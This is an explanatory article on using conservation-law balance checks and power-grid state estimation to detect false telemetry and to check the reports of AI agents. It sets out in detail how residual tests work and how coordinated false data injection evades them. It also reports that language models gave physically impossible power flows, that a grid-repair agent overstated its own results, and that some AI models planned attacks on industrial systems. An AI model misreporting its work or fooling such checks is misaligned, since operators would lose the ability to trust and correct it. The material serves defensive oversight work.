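# Conservation laws as tamper-evident checks on AI agents in physical systems

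## How a conservation law can expose false data

Under a conservation law, a quantity such as mass or energy cannot be created or destroyed, so whatever enters a pipe, tank or power line must either leave it or stay inside. Engineers use these laws to predict how equipment will behave and to check measurements. If the meter readings from one piece of equipment cannot all be true, something is wrong with the readings or the equipment. Operators of power grids, waterworks and nuclear sites have used such checks for decades.

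These checks now apply to AI agents as well. An AI agent is a program built on a learned model that chooses actions, or issues reports others act on, with limited human supervision. In a power system or a factory, it relies on telemetry, the measurements that equipment sends to a remote operator or program, and cannot physically inspect the equipment. A balance check makes telemetry tamper-evident, meaning that alteration leaves a visible trace. It does not prevent alteration, and it misses some changes that are too small or that offset each other so that the balance still holds.

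### The balance equation

To use a conservation law, an engineer draws a boundary around some equipment and counts everything that crosses it over a period of time. The rule is then

inflow − outflow = change in storage.

For a water tank, storage is the volume of water, which can be calculated from the level and the width of the tank. For a battery, it is the stored energy, and the outflow includes the heat lost in charging. A junction in a full pipe cannot store anything, so the right-hand side is zero and the inflow equals the outflow at every moment. The same is true of a bus, the point in an electrical network where lines, generators and loads meet. The power supplied by the generators there, minus the power drawn by the loads, must equal the power that leaves along the lines.

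A conservation law is exact, but any check based on it is approximate because meters have errors, two readings may come from slightly different moments, and water or current may cross the boundary at a point with no meter.

Engineers also rely on looser relations than conservation laws. Both are physical invariants, which are relations between measured quantities that hold in normal operation because of physics or plant design. For example, when a certain pump runs with its valve open, the flow should lie in a known range. Wear in the pump can push the flow out of that range even if no one has falsified the data, but it cannot break the conservation of mass, which is why conservation laws are the strictest invariants.

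### A junction with three meters

Suppose one pipe brings water to a junction and two pipes carry it away, with a meter on each. Every meter has a standard error of 1 unit, so its readings typically differ from the true flow by about that much. Any two meters are enough to calculate all three flows. The third provides redundancy, a measurement beyond those needed to determine the state of the system. The check depends on this redundancy because with only two meters there would be nothing to compare.

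Suppose the meters read 100 units on the way in, and 60 and 37 on the way out, leaving a gap of 3. Independent errors add as squares, so if each meter has a standard error of 1 unit, the balance has a standard error of √(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3, or about 1.73 units. The gap is therefore 1.7 standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, working meters will produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve, which is too often to justify sending out a repair crew. If the readings were 100, 60 and 30 instead, the gap would be 10 units, or 5.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large less than once in a hundred million readings.

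The alarm does not show which meter is at fault. Operators can calculate a residual for each meter, which is its reading minus the value implied by the equations and the other measurements. The inlet and first outlet readings imply a flow of 40 units in the second outlet, but the meter there reads 30, so its residual is −10. The first outlet's meter reads 60 against an implied 70, which is also a residual of −10, and the inlet's meter reads 100 against an implied 90, a residual of +10. Because all three residuals are the same size, they give no reason to suspect one meter more than another. All three meters could even be right, if water is escaping through a crack before it reaches the outflow meters. An extra meter further along the second outlet would help, because a reading of 40 there would cast doubt on the 30. A transmission grid has thousands of measurements, and its operators run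 statistical tests on the residuals together.

The operator also has to choose a tolerance, the largest residual to accept as ordinary error without raising an alarm. A false alarm is an alarm over sound data, and a missed detection is a failure to raise one over false data. For the junction, with one check a minute and independent bell-curve errors, the tolerance affects false alarms and missed detections as follows.

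| Tolerance | False alarms | Chance that one check misses an error of 3 units | Chance that one check misses an error of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors (3.5 units) | about 66 a day | 61% | under 0.01% |
| 3 standard errors (5.2 units) | about 4 a day | 90% | 0.3% |
| 4 standard errors (6.9 units) | one in 11 days | 99% | 4% |

None of these settings is much use for detecting a single error of 3 units. If the error persists, averaging the balance over 16 checks reduces its standard error to 0.43 units, which makes a steady gap of 3 units easy to detect. But averaging removes only random scatter. If a meter always reads slightly high, a long average will trigger an alarm over that harmless bias unless the operator has allowed for it.

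Mistaken alarms from AI systems distract operators, cause needless downtime and can lead to further human error, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with Australian and other partners for the owners of plants and networks. The same warning applies to false alarms from a balance check whose tolerance is too tight.

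More elaborate detectors face the same trade-off. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, study a detector for false data injection, the deliberate falsification of measurements to mislead whoever relies on them. They bound its false alarms when attackers interfere only occasionally, and prove that it rarely misses an attacker whose interference has a certain minimum energy. The second guarantee does not cover weaker interference. Attacks can also get past a balance check by respecting conservation, and such attacks on water networks can persist for long periods, according to research reviewed in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026).

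### Where false data comes from

Instruments break, drift and jam. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, a 2025 essay by the security writers Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, gives the example of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, when faulty sensor data led an automated flight-control system to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. Balances are well suited to catching instrument faults because a fault in one meter seldom comes with an equal and opposite fault in its neighbour, so a large fault usually leaves a gap in the balance.

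A person may also alter telemetry after a sound instrument has produced it, and not only to provoke a bad action. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that forged sensor traces can hide a real physical anomaly, so that the control room sees a normal plant while the actual plant is in trouble. Concern about attacks on industrial systems is growing. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that when the security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan such attacks, three of them succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Deliberate falsification is harder to detect with a balance than a broken meter is, because someone who alters data on purpose can choose which numbers to change.

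The agent itself may also report something untrue, even when every instrument works and nobody has altered the telemetry. It may have miscalculated, invented a figure or tried to mislead. Using a balance check doesn't require knowing which of these happened.

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, used a conservation law to measure such errors. They gave three large language models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the data of standard test networks with 14 to 118 buses and asked for the voltages and the power flow on each line. They varied the loads and generator settings at random, 40 times per network, so that the models could not recite published answers. At each bus, they subtracted the reported line flows from the net power entering there. The result should be zero. Without tools, the models' average gap from zero ranged from 1.24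 megawatts on the smallest network to 95.19 megawatts on the largest. When the models could call a solver, a conventional program that computes the flows from the network's equations, the gap fell below a millionth of a megawatt.

On the 118-bus network, the unaided models' voltages were off by less than 1% on average, but the power balance failed badly. A reader who looked only at the voltages might have noticed nothing. Rounding the solver's figures for the final answer raised the gap in the power balance to about a thousandth of a megawatt, so even here a tolerance of zero would have produced only false alarms.

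*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives the general reason for such failures. A generative model learns to produce likely continuations of the patterns in its training data, but that training does not force its output to satisfy flow conservation or any other balance. The model can therefore produce a schedule or a set of flows that looks ordinary but is impossible.

An agent can also be wrong about its own work. Rojas and colleagues built one that tries to repair faults in a simulated grid. They ignored its own report of the results and instead re-ran the solver on the network as the agent had left it, counting the remaining violations of operating limits. By that measure, the agent fully repaired 17 of 39 cases. This is a check against a simulation, though, and on a real grid only meters can show whether the repair took place.

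### What a signed log adds

A common way to protect records is to sign them. The meter, or the computer next to it, holds a secret key and uses it to attach a short code to each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code matches the reading. If somebody later changes even one digit, the two no longer match, so a signed log is tamper-evident too. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, count tamper-evident logs among the things investigators need in order to reconstruct what an agent did and who was responsible.

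The signature shows that the record came from the holder of the key and has not changed since, but not that the reading was true. As Schneier and Ottenheimer write, "Encrypting corrupted data just locks in errors." If the second outflow meter at the junction has jammed at 30, the log will contain a long series of false readings of 30, each with a valid signature. An agent can sign a false report just as easily.

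Unlike a signature, the balance check can expose the jammed meter within minutes, but it cannot establish which device sent a number or whether someone has since replaced one consistent set of records with another. Because each method can detect problems the other misses, Schneier and Ottenheimer recommend both signing sensor data and comparing diverse inputs.

### AI agents in power and industrial systems

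Most AI in industrial plants is still of an older, narrower kind. CISA and its partners describe predictive models that run close to the machinery and spot anomalies or estimate when a part will need maintenance. They place large language models mainly in business networks, where the models may work on data exported from the plant. Control rooms use machine learning for advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes systems that can give staff recommendations in real time. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is paying for more such tools to manage grid operations and support operators.

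Agents built on language models have so far been used mostly for analysis. In the design that Rojas and colleagues recommend, the model turns a plain-language request into inputs for a solver, which does the computing. A check outside the agent, called a gate, must then approve the result before anyone sees it. One of their agents uses this design to schedule electric vehicle charging. On 20 days of data from a real charging site, it matched the solver's optimum every time, while the same language models without the solver left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much requested energy undelivered. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents software that lets agents run grid simulations for the companies that operate high-voltage grids, and calls it a first step. Its requirements include human oversight and a traceable record of the work.

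Control is further off, but some researchers clearly want agents to do it. Licensed dispatchers still do work in person such as deciding which problem to solve next and turning a solution into switching orders in the right sequence. *A-CPES* (2026) argues that the number of dispatchers cannot grow as fast as the grid's complexity, and proposes that agents take over the whole loop behind authorization gates. The design is meant to be settled before deployment, and the paper describes no working control room. Rojas and colleagues still list real-time control among the open problems.

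Accurate inputs matter more as agents move from analysis to action. Al-Refai and colleagues describe the usual agent as a loop that observes its surroundings, reasons about them, acts, and updates its memory before observing again. An error in observation carries through the later steps and can accumulate over later rounds, and some actions in a physical system can't be undone.

A trusted solver will still give a wrong answer if its input is false. At the junction, a solver given an inflow of 100 and a first outflow of 60 will compute a second outflow of 40, and the flows will balance. If the true inflow is 90, that answer is wrong, but the error shows only when the answer is compared with the second outlet's meter reading of 30, which the solver did not use. A balance test on an agent's calculations can therefore catch arithmetic errors, but testing the underlying data requires measurements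 that were not used in the calculation.

The check also needs a record of the data the agent used, and many companies do not keep one. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York is auditing its utilities' use of AI, citing the risk in a "growing dependency". *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read before it acted. Without that record, a utility cannot test after an incident whether the readings its agent used balanced.

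## Finding bad measurements in a transmission grid

With three meters at a pipe junction, operators can tell that a reading is wrong, but not which one. A transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power between regions, has more redundant measurements because physical equations link the flow on each line to the flows around it. Software can therefore often identify the faulty meter and continue without its readings.

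The technique, state estimation, computes the most likely condition of a whole network from noisy, redundant measurements and the network's equations. It dates from around 1970, and Kekatos, in lecture notes at Purdue University, credits its statistical form to Fred Schweppe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Power System Static-State Estimation, Part I*, Schweppe and Wildes (1970) defined the state of a power system as the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus. The voltage in a grid rises and falls in a regular wave, and the angle is how far the wave at one bus is ahead of or behind the wave at a reference bus. Anyone who knows these values at every bus can calculate the power on every line, including lines without a meter.

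*Static state estimation in electric power systems* (Schweppe and Handschin, 1974) lists four kinds of error that an estimator has to cope with. Meters and communications have small random errors. Equipment figures, such as line resistance, are uncertain. Failed meters or links send bad data, and faulty signals give the wrong status for switches and circuit breakers. The standard statistical tests look for failed meters and work less well when the network records are wrong.

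Grid operators use the estimate to spot abnormal conditions and decide whether to intervene (Sayghe, Hu and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*). Many security and market calculations also start from it, including contingency analysis, which works out what would happen if a particular line or generator failed. A wrong estimate can therefore lead to poor dispatch decisions, financial losses in the energy market and a higher risk of outages (Yildiz, Abur and colleagues, 2026, *Graph Neural Network-Assisted Methods for Resolving State Estimator Divergence*).

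### The measurement model

The simplest version of state estimation relates the readings to the state with a linear equation:

z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown state values, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of known numbers with one row for each meter, and each row describes how that meter's reading depends on the state.

This linear version rests on the DC approximation, so called because its equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit, although the grid itself runs on alternating current. Sayghe and colleagues list its assumptions: the lines have negligible resistance, every voltage magnitude sits at its nominal value, and the angles at neighbouring buses differ only slightly. The power flowing from bus i to bus j is then

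P_ij = b_ij (θ_i − θ_j),

where θ is the angle at each bus and b_ij is a constant for the line. Doubling the difference in angle doubles the flow. Because the reference bus has an angle of zero by definition, a network of N buses has N − 1 unknowns.

The full AC equations keep the voltage magnitudes and the resistance. They also include reactive power, which surges back and forth in each cycle without doing any net work. The real power P and reactive power Q entering the network at bus i are

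P_i = V_i Σ_j V_j (G_ij cos θ_ij + B_ij sin θ_ij)

Q_i = V_i Σ_j V_j (G_ij sin θ_ij − B_ij cos θ_ij),

where V is voltage magnitude, θ_ij is the difference in angle between two buses, and G_ij and B_ij are constants that depend on the lines. There are now 2N − 1 unknowns, so a 118-bus network has 235 instead of 117. The AC equations also account for the heat lost in each line, which in a DC balance would look like a small discrepancy between the meters at its two ends.

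No simple formula solves the AC equations. The software starts from a guess, replaces the curved equations with straight-line approximations around that guess, solves those, and repeats from the new answer until the answer stops changing. As Kekatos notes, the AC problem is non-convex, so the search can settle on an answer that is not the best one. The search can also fail to settle at all, in which case engineers say that the estimator has not converged, and the operators have no usable estimate.

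### Least squares and the two tests

Since the readings contain errors, usually no state fits all of them exactly. Weighted least squares, the most common method, picks the state that minimizes

J(x) = Σ (reading − value implied by x)² / σ²,

where σ is the standard error of each meter. Dividing by σ² gives accurate meters more influence, so a meter with a standard error of 1 megawatt (MW) counts four times as much as one with a standard error of 2 MW. If the errors follow bell curves, the result is also the state that makes the observed readings most probable. In the linear case the answer is

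x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W is a table with the values 1/σ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the fitted values Hx̂ from the readings z gives the residuals.

Squaring gives large errors a strong influence on the fit. According to *Enhanced Single and Multiple Bad Data Processing* (2019), a doctoral thesis from Washington State University, even one bad reading can significantly affect the solution. Bad-data detection applies statistical tests to the residuals to find such readings before anyone relies on the estimate.

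The chi-square test looks at all the residuals together. If every meter is working and the errors follow bell curves, J at the best fit follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, the number of spare readings left after the fit uses one for each unknown. J then averages m − n, and a standard table gives a threshold that it exceeds only, say, one time in a hundred. A J above that threshold suggests bad data. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) points out that the test has no lower limit, because bad data normally makes the residuals larger. The test therefore doesn't flag readings that fit suspiciously well.

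To find the meter responsible, the software runs the largest normalized residual test. It divides each residual by that residual's own standard error, which it takes from the table

Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ,

where R holds the meters' values of σ² on its diagonal. The diagonal of Ω contains the square of each residual's standard error. If the largest normalized residual exceeds a threshold, commonly 3, the software removes that reading and estimates the state again. It continues until no residual exceeds the threshold.

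### A three-bus example

Suppose three identical lines connect three buses in a triangle, and each line carries 10 MW for every degree of difference between the angles at its ends. Bus 1 is the reference. If the angle is −5 degrees at bus 2 and −8 degrees at bus 3, then 50 MW flows from bus 1 to bus 2, 80 MW from bus 1 to bus 3, and 30 MW from bus 2 to bus 3. The generator at bus 1 must inject 130 MW. Four meters measure the three flows and the injection, each with a standard error of 2 MW. With four measurements and two unknown angles, there are two degrees of freedom.

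Now the meter on line 1-3 is faulty and reads 110 MW, while the other three show the true values. No pair of angles can match all four readings. Least squares gives −5 and −9 degrees, with the following results in megawatts (the last column has no unit).

| Meter | True value | Reading | Fitted value | Residual | Standard error of residual | Normalized residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1-2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.63 | 0 |
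| Line 1-3 | 80 | 110 | 90 | +20 | 1.63 | 12.2 |
| Line 2-3 | 30 | 30 | 40 | −10 | 1.15 | 8.7 |
| Injection at bus 1 | 130 | 130 | 140 | −10 | 1.15 | 8.7 |

Dividing the residuals by 2 MW, squaring them and adding them up gives J = 0 + 100 + 25 + 25 = 150. This exceeds 9.21, the 99% threshold for two degrees of freedom, so the measurements fail the chi-square test.

The fit spreads the faulty meter's error into the residuals of other meters, so two sound meters have residuals of −10 MW and normalized residuals far above 3. The faulty meter, on line 1-3, still has the largest normalized residual, 12.2. When the software removes that meter's reading and fits the rest, the estimated angles are −5 and −8 degrees and the other three readings agree exactly.

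The software can also correct the suspect reading instead of removing it, by subtracting an estimate of the error, as *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes. In this network, two-thirds of an error in the line 1-3 meter appears in that meter's residual. A residual of 20 MW therefore implies an error of 30 MW, and subtracting that from the reading of 110 MW gives the true value of 80 MW.

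The test picked the right meter because no normalized residual can be larger than the faulty meter's when only one reading is wrong and the others are exact. *Normalized Deleted Residual Test for Identifying Interacting Bad Data* (Salehi Dobakhshari, Terzija and Azizi, 2022) states this as the theorem behind the test. Any other meter's normalized residual equals the faulty meter's multiplied by the strength of the correlation between the two residuals, which is never more than 1. The correlation between line 1-3 and line 2-3 has a strength of 0.71, and 12.2 × 0.71 gives 8.7. The residuals at the pipe junction tied because they were all perfectly correlated.

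Small errors can go undetected, as at the junction. An error of about 7 MW on line 1-3 would give that meter a normalized residual of 3 on average, but measurement noise would make it fall below the threshold about half the time. Removing the first meter also leaves the other three with only one spare reading between them, so a second fault would produce another three-way tie.

### The tests on a large network

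On a large network, the chi-square test can miss a single bad meter. *Bad Data Detection*, a page in an Oracle software manual, gives the example of an estimate with 500 degrees of freedom and a 95% threshold of about 553. An error large enough to give one meter a normalized residual of 6, twice the usual limit, would raise the average value of J by 6², from 500 to 536. J would still fall below the threshold about two times in three.

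The order of the tests matters. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) describes a widely used sequence in which the software calculates normalized residuals only after the measurements fail the chi-square test. In the 500-degree example, that sequence would often miss the bad meter even though the residual test could have found it. The procedure in *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* avoids this problem by checking the largest normalized residual without running a chi-square test first.

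But checking every residual separately causes more false alarms. About three in a thousand good readings will have a normalized residual above 3 by chance, so a grid with several thousand meters would have false alarms in nearly every run. A higher threshold reduces them. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) uses a threshold of 4 on a simulated local network. With clean data, the largest normalized residual stayed below 3.63 in 99% of cases. The chi-square test, set to allow false alarms 1% of the time, raised them only 0.3% of the time.

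### Leverage and critical measurements

A meter's reading influences the fitted value that the software later compares with it. Leverage is the size of that influence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The meter on line 1-3 has a leverage of 1/3, so the fit absorbs a third of any error in its reading and the other two-thirds appears in the residual. The injection meter at bus 1 has a leverage of 2/3, so an error of 30 MW there would leave a residual of only 10 MW, and J would be 75 instead of 150. The tests could still identify that meter, but the smallest error they could detect there is larger than on line 1-3.

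The leverages of all the meters always sum to n, the number of unknowns, so the average leverage is n/m. Adding meters lowers this average, and removing one raises it. When the software drops the reading on line 1-3, the leverage of the injection meter rises from 2/3 to 5/6.

When a measurement has a leverage of 1, the fit matches it exactly, even if it is wrong. Suppose a fourth bus connects only to bus 3, with one meter on the connecting line and none at the new bus. The angle at bus 4 affects no other reading, so some value of that angle will always match the meter. If 40 MW is flowing and the meter reads 400, the estimate will also be 400 and the residual will be zero. Engineers call this a critical measurement because they cannot determine the state without it. They have no other reading to check it against, so neither test can detect an error in it, however large.

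Nearly critical meters are almost as hard to check. In Xia's simulation, which had few meters for the size of the network, only 1% of the error in a typical solar power reading appeared in that reading's own residual. The error would have to reach about 30 standard errors before the normalized residual averaged 3. Sayghe and colleagues also describe bad readings with high leverage as a known difficulty for the largest normalized residual test.

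A grid might have twice as many meters as unknowns and still have these weak spots, such as a remote line whose only meter is critical. To know whether they can trust a particular reading, operators need to look at its own leverage.

### Several errors at once

The theorem about the largest normalized residual covers a single bad reading. It extends easily to several bad readings in distant parts of the grid, because their residuals barely affect each other and engineers can treat each region separately. It is harder to extend when the residuals of two bad readings are strongly correlated.

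Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues illustrate this with another three-bus network, in which the errors of two faulty meters cancel. Customers at bus 3 draw 0.6 units of power, but the load meter there reads 0.5. The bus 3 meter on the line to bus 2 shows 0.134 units leaving instead of 0.034. The load reading is too low by the same amount that the line reading is too high, so the flows at bus 3 still balance. The largest normalized residual, 5.81, belongs to an accurate meter at the other end of the same line, so the standard procedure would detect a problem but discard a good reading. The faulty line meter has the second-largest residual, 5.56, and the faulty load meter has only 2.76, which is below the usual threshold.

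Errors can cause this kind of mistake even when they do not agree with each other. Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of two bad readings whose residuals affect each other, in which the test wrongly blamed a third, accurate meter for about 10% of all possible combinations of errors.

Their remedy is to recalculate the normalized residuals with one suspect reading left out at a time. In the three-bus case, leaving out the faulty load meter raises the faulty line meter's normalized residual to 7.70, which correctly places it above the sound meter's 6.54. The software can calculate these values from the original residuals and the table Ω without running a new estimate for each suspect, so a utility could add the method to its existing software. The method assumes that bad readings interfere with each other only in pairs, which may not hold when readings are deliberately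 falsified.

### When the network records are wrong

State estimation also relies on a record of which lines are in service. Suppose all four meters in the first three-bus example are working again. Line 2-3 trips, but a faulty signal leaves it marked as in service. Customers still draw 20 MW at bus 2 and 110 MW at bus 3. Lines 1-2 and 1-3 now carry those amounts, and the meter on line 2-3 correctly reads zero.

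The software fits these readings to an outdated model of the network. J rises to 675, and the largest normalized residual, 26, belongs to the meter on line 2-3. That meter's reading of zero is correct, but the software removes it. The other three readings then agree perfectly, since 20 + 110 = 130, so both tests pass and the estimate shows 90 MW on line 2-3, which is carrying no power.

More meters would have exposed the mistake. If 20 MW enters bus 2 and 90 MW leaves it, bus 2 must be supplying 70 MW, but a load meter there would show it drawing 20 MW. An engineer who looked at the rejected reading could also have found the cause, because a zero from a line that is supposed to be carrying power is a reason to check the breaker before discarding the reading.

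The tests may miss smaller mistakes in the records. In Xia's simulation, they caught gross errors, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position, but missed subtler ones, such as a wrong impedance for a single branch line. Chen, Sarma and colleagues (2010) report in *ERCOT's experience in identifying parameter and topology errors using State Estimator* that engineers at the Texas grid operator use the estimator itself to look for faulty records, and rely on several tools to do so.

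A severe mistake can stop the estimator from converging. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a case at one company. NERC oversees the reliability of the North American grid, and ICCP is a protocol that control centres use to exchange data. The database on the company's backup ICCP servers had become corrupted, so its index matched values to the wrong equipment. When the estimator switched to the backup, hundreds of devices appeared to change status at once, and part of the network seemed to have split into two isolated areas. The estimator stopped producing valid solutions until staff restarted the backup servers. In the meantime, the company used another method to assess the grid and asked its regional coordinator to watch for contingencies. The investigation did not establish how the corruption happened. NERC recommended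 a display that shows the values from every source next to the estimate, so staff can see where they differ.

Out-of-date readings cause similar trouble. When a communication link fails, operators may keep using the last values they received. Yildiz and colleagues tested this on a simulated 300-bus network. When the load had changed by 1% since the readings froze, J was 276, compared with 13 when a neural network filled in the missing values from the rest of the grid. After a 10% change, the estimator did not converge. Frozen readings can therefore set off a bad-data alarm even though each one was correct when the meter took it. The neural network's estimates may be less reliable if the area without data is large or has few connections to the rest of the grid.

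Yildiz and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer from the surrounding measurements which breakers were open. On a simulated 30-bus grid with five breakers, it identified every breaker's status correctly, including in combinations of open and closed breakers it had not seen in training. In their design, a conventional method based on the grid's network equations then checks and corrects the neural network's answer.

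### Performance in control rooms

The two tests remain standard. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) describes residual checks as the usual first line of defence against malicious measurements in control centres. According to Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues, the largest normalized residual test is still the most popular way to identify the bad reading. Estimation is also fast enough to be practical. In *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025), a newer estimator and a conventional one each took less than a minute per estimate on a laptop for a network of 2,383 buses.

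ERCOT's *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2017) requires the Texas grid's state estimator to converge in 98% of runs each month, and notes that a good estimate does not require a meter at every point in the network. The estimator converged in 99.98% of runs in 2025, according to the *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026), the annual report of Texas RE, which monitors the grid's reliability.

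The incoming data is less dependable. Texas RE puts telemetry availability at about 96% overall, but at 92.4% for the points critical to the estimator. Texas RE's *Resource Adequacy Detailed Analysis* reports that an average of 8,380 telemetry points a month, or 4.44% of the total, failed the availability standard. A missing reading raises the leverage of nearby meters and makes their errors harder to find, though it does not corrupt the estimate as a false reading does.

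Texas also checks the balance at each bus directly from the raw readings. The tolerance is 5 MW or 5% of the normal rating of the largest line there, whichever is greater. If that line is rated at 1,000 MW, a gap of up to 50 MW is acceptable. A separate standard limits the residual, which is the difference between a meter's reading and the estimate. On most high-voltage equipment, the residual should stay below 10 MW or 10% of the emergency rating, whichever is greater, in 99.5% of samples. On the lines that cause most of the congestion, where errors cost more, it should stay below 10 MW or 3%, whichever is greater, in 95% of samples.

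These figures are good evidence that the software runs reliably on a large grid, but weaker evidence that it finds bad data, because an estimator can converge on a wrong answer, as it did for the tripped line. Convergence and availability rates also do not show how many false readings the tests caught or how many sound ones they rejected. The 2019 thesis from Washington State concludes that finding bad data is still difficult, even though control rooms have used estimators for more than four decades.

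The tests also depend on the computers and people around them. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* refers to 521 failures of control-room management systems that companies voluntarily reported between October 2013 and April 2019. Texas RE reviewed five losses of monitoring or control in 2025 that lasted about 79 minutes on average. It traces them to ordinary causes such as a failed network switch, a corrupted database file and a backup power supply that did not work.

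An alarm can fail even when the data is good. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 blackout, describes how alarm software stalled that afternoon at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The control system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring organizations, but for more than an hour nobody in the control room realized that the alarms had stopped. When other companies phoned to report signs of trouble, the operators discounted the warnings because their own out-of-date information showed nothing wrong.

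## Coordinated false data in power grids and the defences against it

Residual tests check for readings that disagree, so they work best when one meter fails and its neighbours do not. In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that falsified readings consistent with the network equations do not raise the residual, so the tests cannot detect them.

The estimated state of the grid is then physically possible but wrong. Even a detected attack can leave operators unable to estimate the state of part of the network (*Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system*, 2026).

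Tightening the tolerance doesn't help, because the residual is no larger than ordinary meter noise would make it. Morgenstern and Routtenberg (2020), in *Structural-constrained Methods for the Identification of False Data Injection Attacks*, conclude that any method based solely on the network equations should be expected to fail. A defence therefore needs other information, such as a reading the forger cannot change or a property of the grid the forger does not know.

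### How realistic the threat is

These defences cost money, so it matters how likely such an attack is. One reason to doubt the threat is that the forger must know a great deal and be able to alter many readings together. Drayer and Routtenberg (2018), in *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*, note that fooling an estimator that uses the full AC equations takes far more knowledge than fooling one that uses the DC approximation. *Proactive Topology Change in Smart Grid Operation* (2026) notes that Stuxnet, the worm that attacked the controllers of uranium centrifuges, similarly required complete access to real-time control data and a thorough understanding of the system.

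The usual reply is that determined groups can obtain both. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, note that an attacker who lacks a model of the grid may be able to infer one from past operating data. On access, *Proactive Topology Change in Smart Grid Operation* reports that the group behind Triton, a 2017 attack on the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, has probed the networks of dozens of electric utilities in the United States and the Asia-Pacific region. However, probing a network falls far short of controlling its meters.

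The other objection is that there are no confirmed cases on working grids. Sayghe and colleagues cite the cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016, the first of which cut power to more than 200,000 customers. Those attacks showed that intruders can get into grid control systems, but not that anyone has fed a state estimator a coordinated set of false readings. Defenders can answer that a successful forgery would raise no alarm, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. But a forgery with serious consequences would probably leave other traces, such as an overloaded line or a generator running unnecessarily.

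The evidence supports treating coordinated falsification as possible but difficult, so a defence that is cheap or also helps with ordinary faults is easier to justify than an expensive one with no other use.

### Securing a chosen set of meters

One of the earliest proposed defences was to secure enough meters to determine the grid's state from their readings alone. The three-bus network in the previous section has two unknown angles. If the meters on lines 1-2 and 1-3 are secure, their readings determine both angles, and a large false reading from either of the other two meters will conflict with them. Securing only one meter would leave one angle open to falsification.

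Full protection therefore requires at least as many secured readings as there are unknowns, and those readings alone must be enough to determine the state. Under the DC approximation, a 118-bus network needs at least 117. The software also needs a list of the secure meters. Otherwise, when readings conflict, it might discard a correct one, as it did when the records were wrong about line 2-3.

Few utilities could afford to secure so many meters at once, so researchers have looked for the best use of a limited budget. Sayghe and colleagues describe a method that calculates how many meters a forger would have to control to falsify each reading unnoticed. It then selects the meters to secure to raise either the lowest of those numbers or their average.

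In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) class this as a defence with high capital costs, because it requires hardware such as tamper-proof controllers that can encrypt their data. Encryption also adds computing work and delay. An operator who trusts only the secured readings loses much of the redundancy that helps to find ordinary faults.

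### Synchronized phasor measurements

A phasor measurement unit directly measures the voltage and its angle at a bus and stamps each reading with GPS time. With conventional meters, the software can only infer the angle from power flows. If the estimate puts bus 3 at −12 degrees and a trustworthy phasor unit there measures −8, the operator knows something is wrong even if all the power readings agree with each other.

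Phasor units are expensive to install widely, so Sayghe and colleagues review methods for choosing where to put a small number of them. The units also depend on accurate time, which a false GPS signal can corrupt. On a 60-hertz grid the voltage wave advances 21,600 degrees every second, so a clock error of 46 millionths of a second shifts the measured angle by about one degree, equivalent to 10 MW on a line in the three-bus network. Drayer and Routtenberg note that such defences treat phasor readings as protected and use them as the reference for everything else. An operator who does the same needs to secure the clocks as well as the data.

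### Changing the grid so that old knowledge goes stale

Moving-target defence changes the grid to make the forger's knowledge of it outdated. Some transmission lines have devices, known as D-FACTS, that can adjust the line's reactance, which determines how much power flows for a given difference in angle. Utilities use them mainly to steer power away from crowded lines. Suppose the operator changes line 1-3 in the three-bus network so that it carries 8 MW per degree instead of 10. Readings forged to fit the old grid may no longer fit the new one, and the ordinary residual tests can then detect them.

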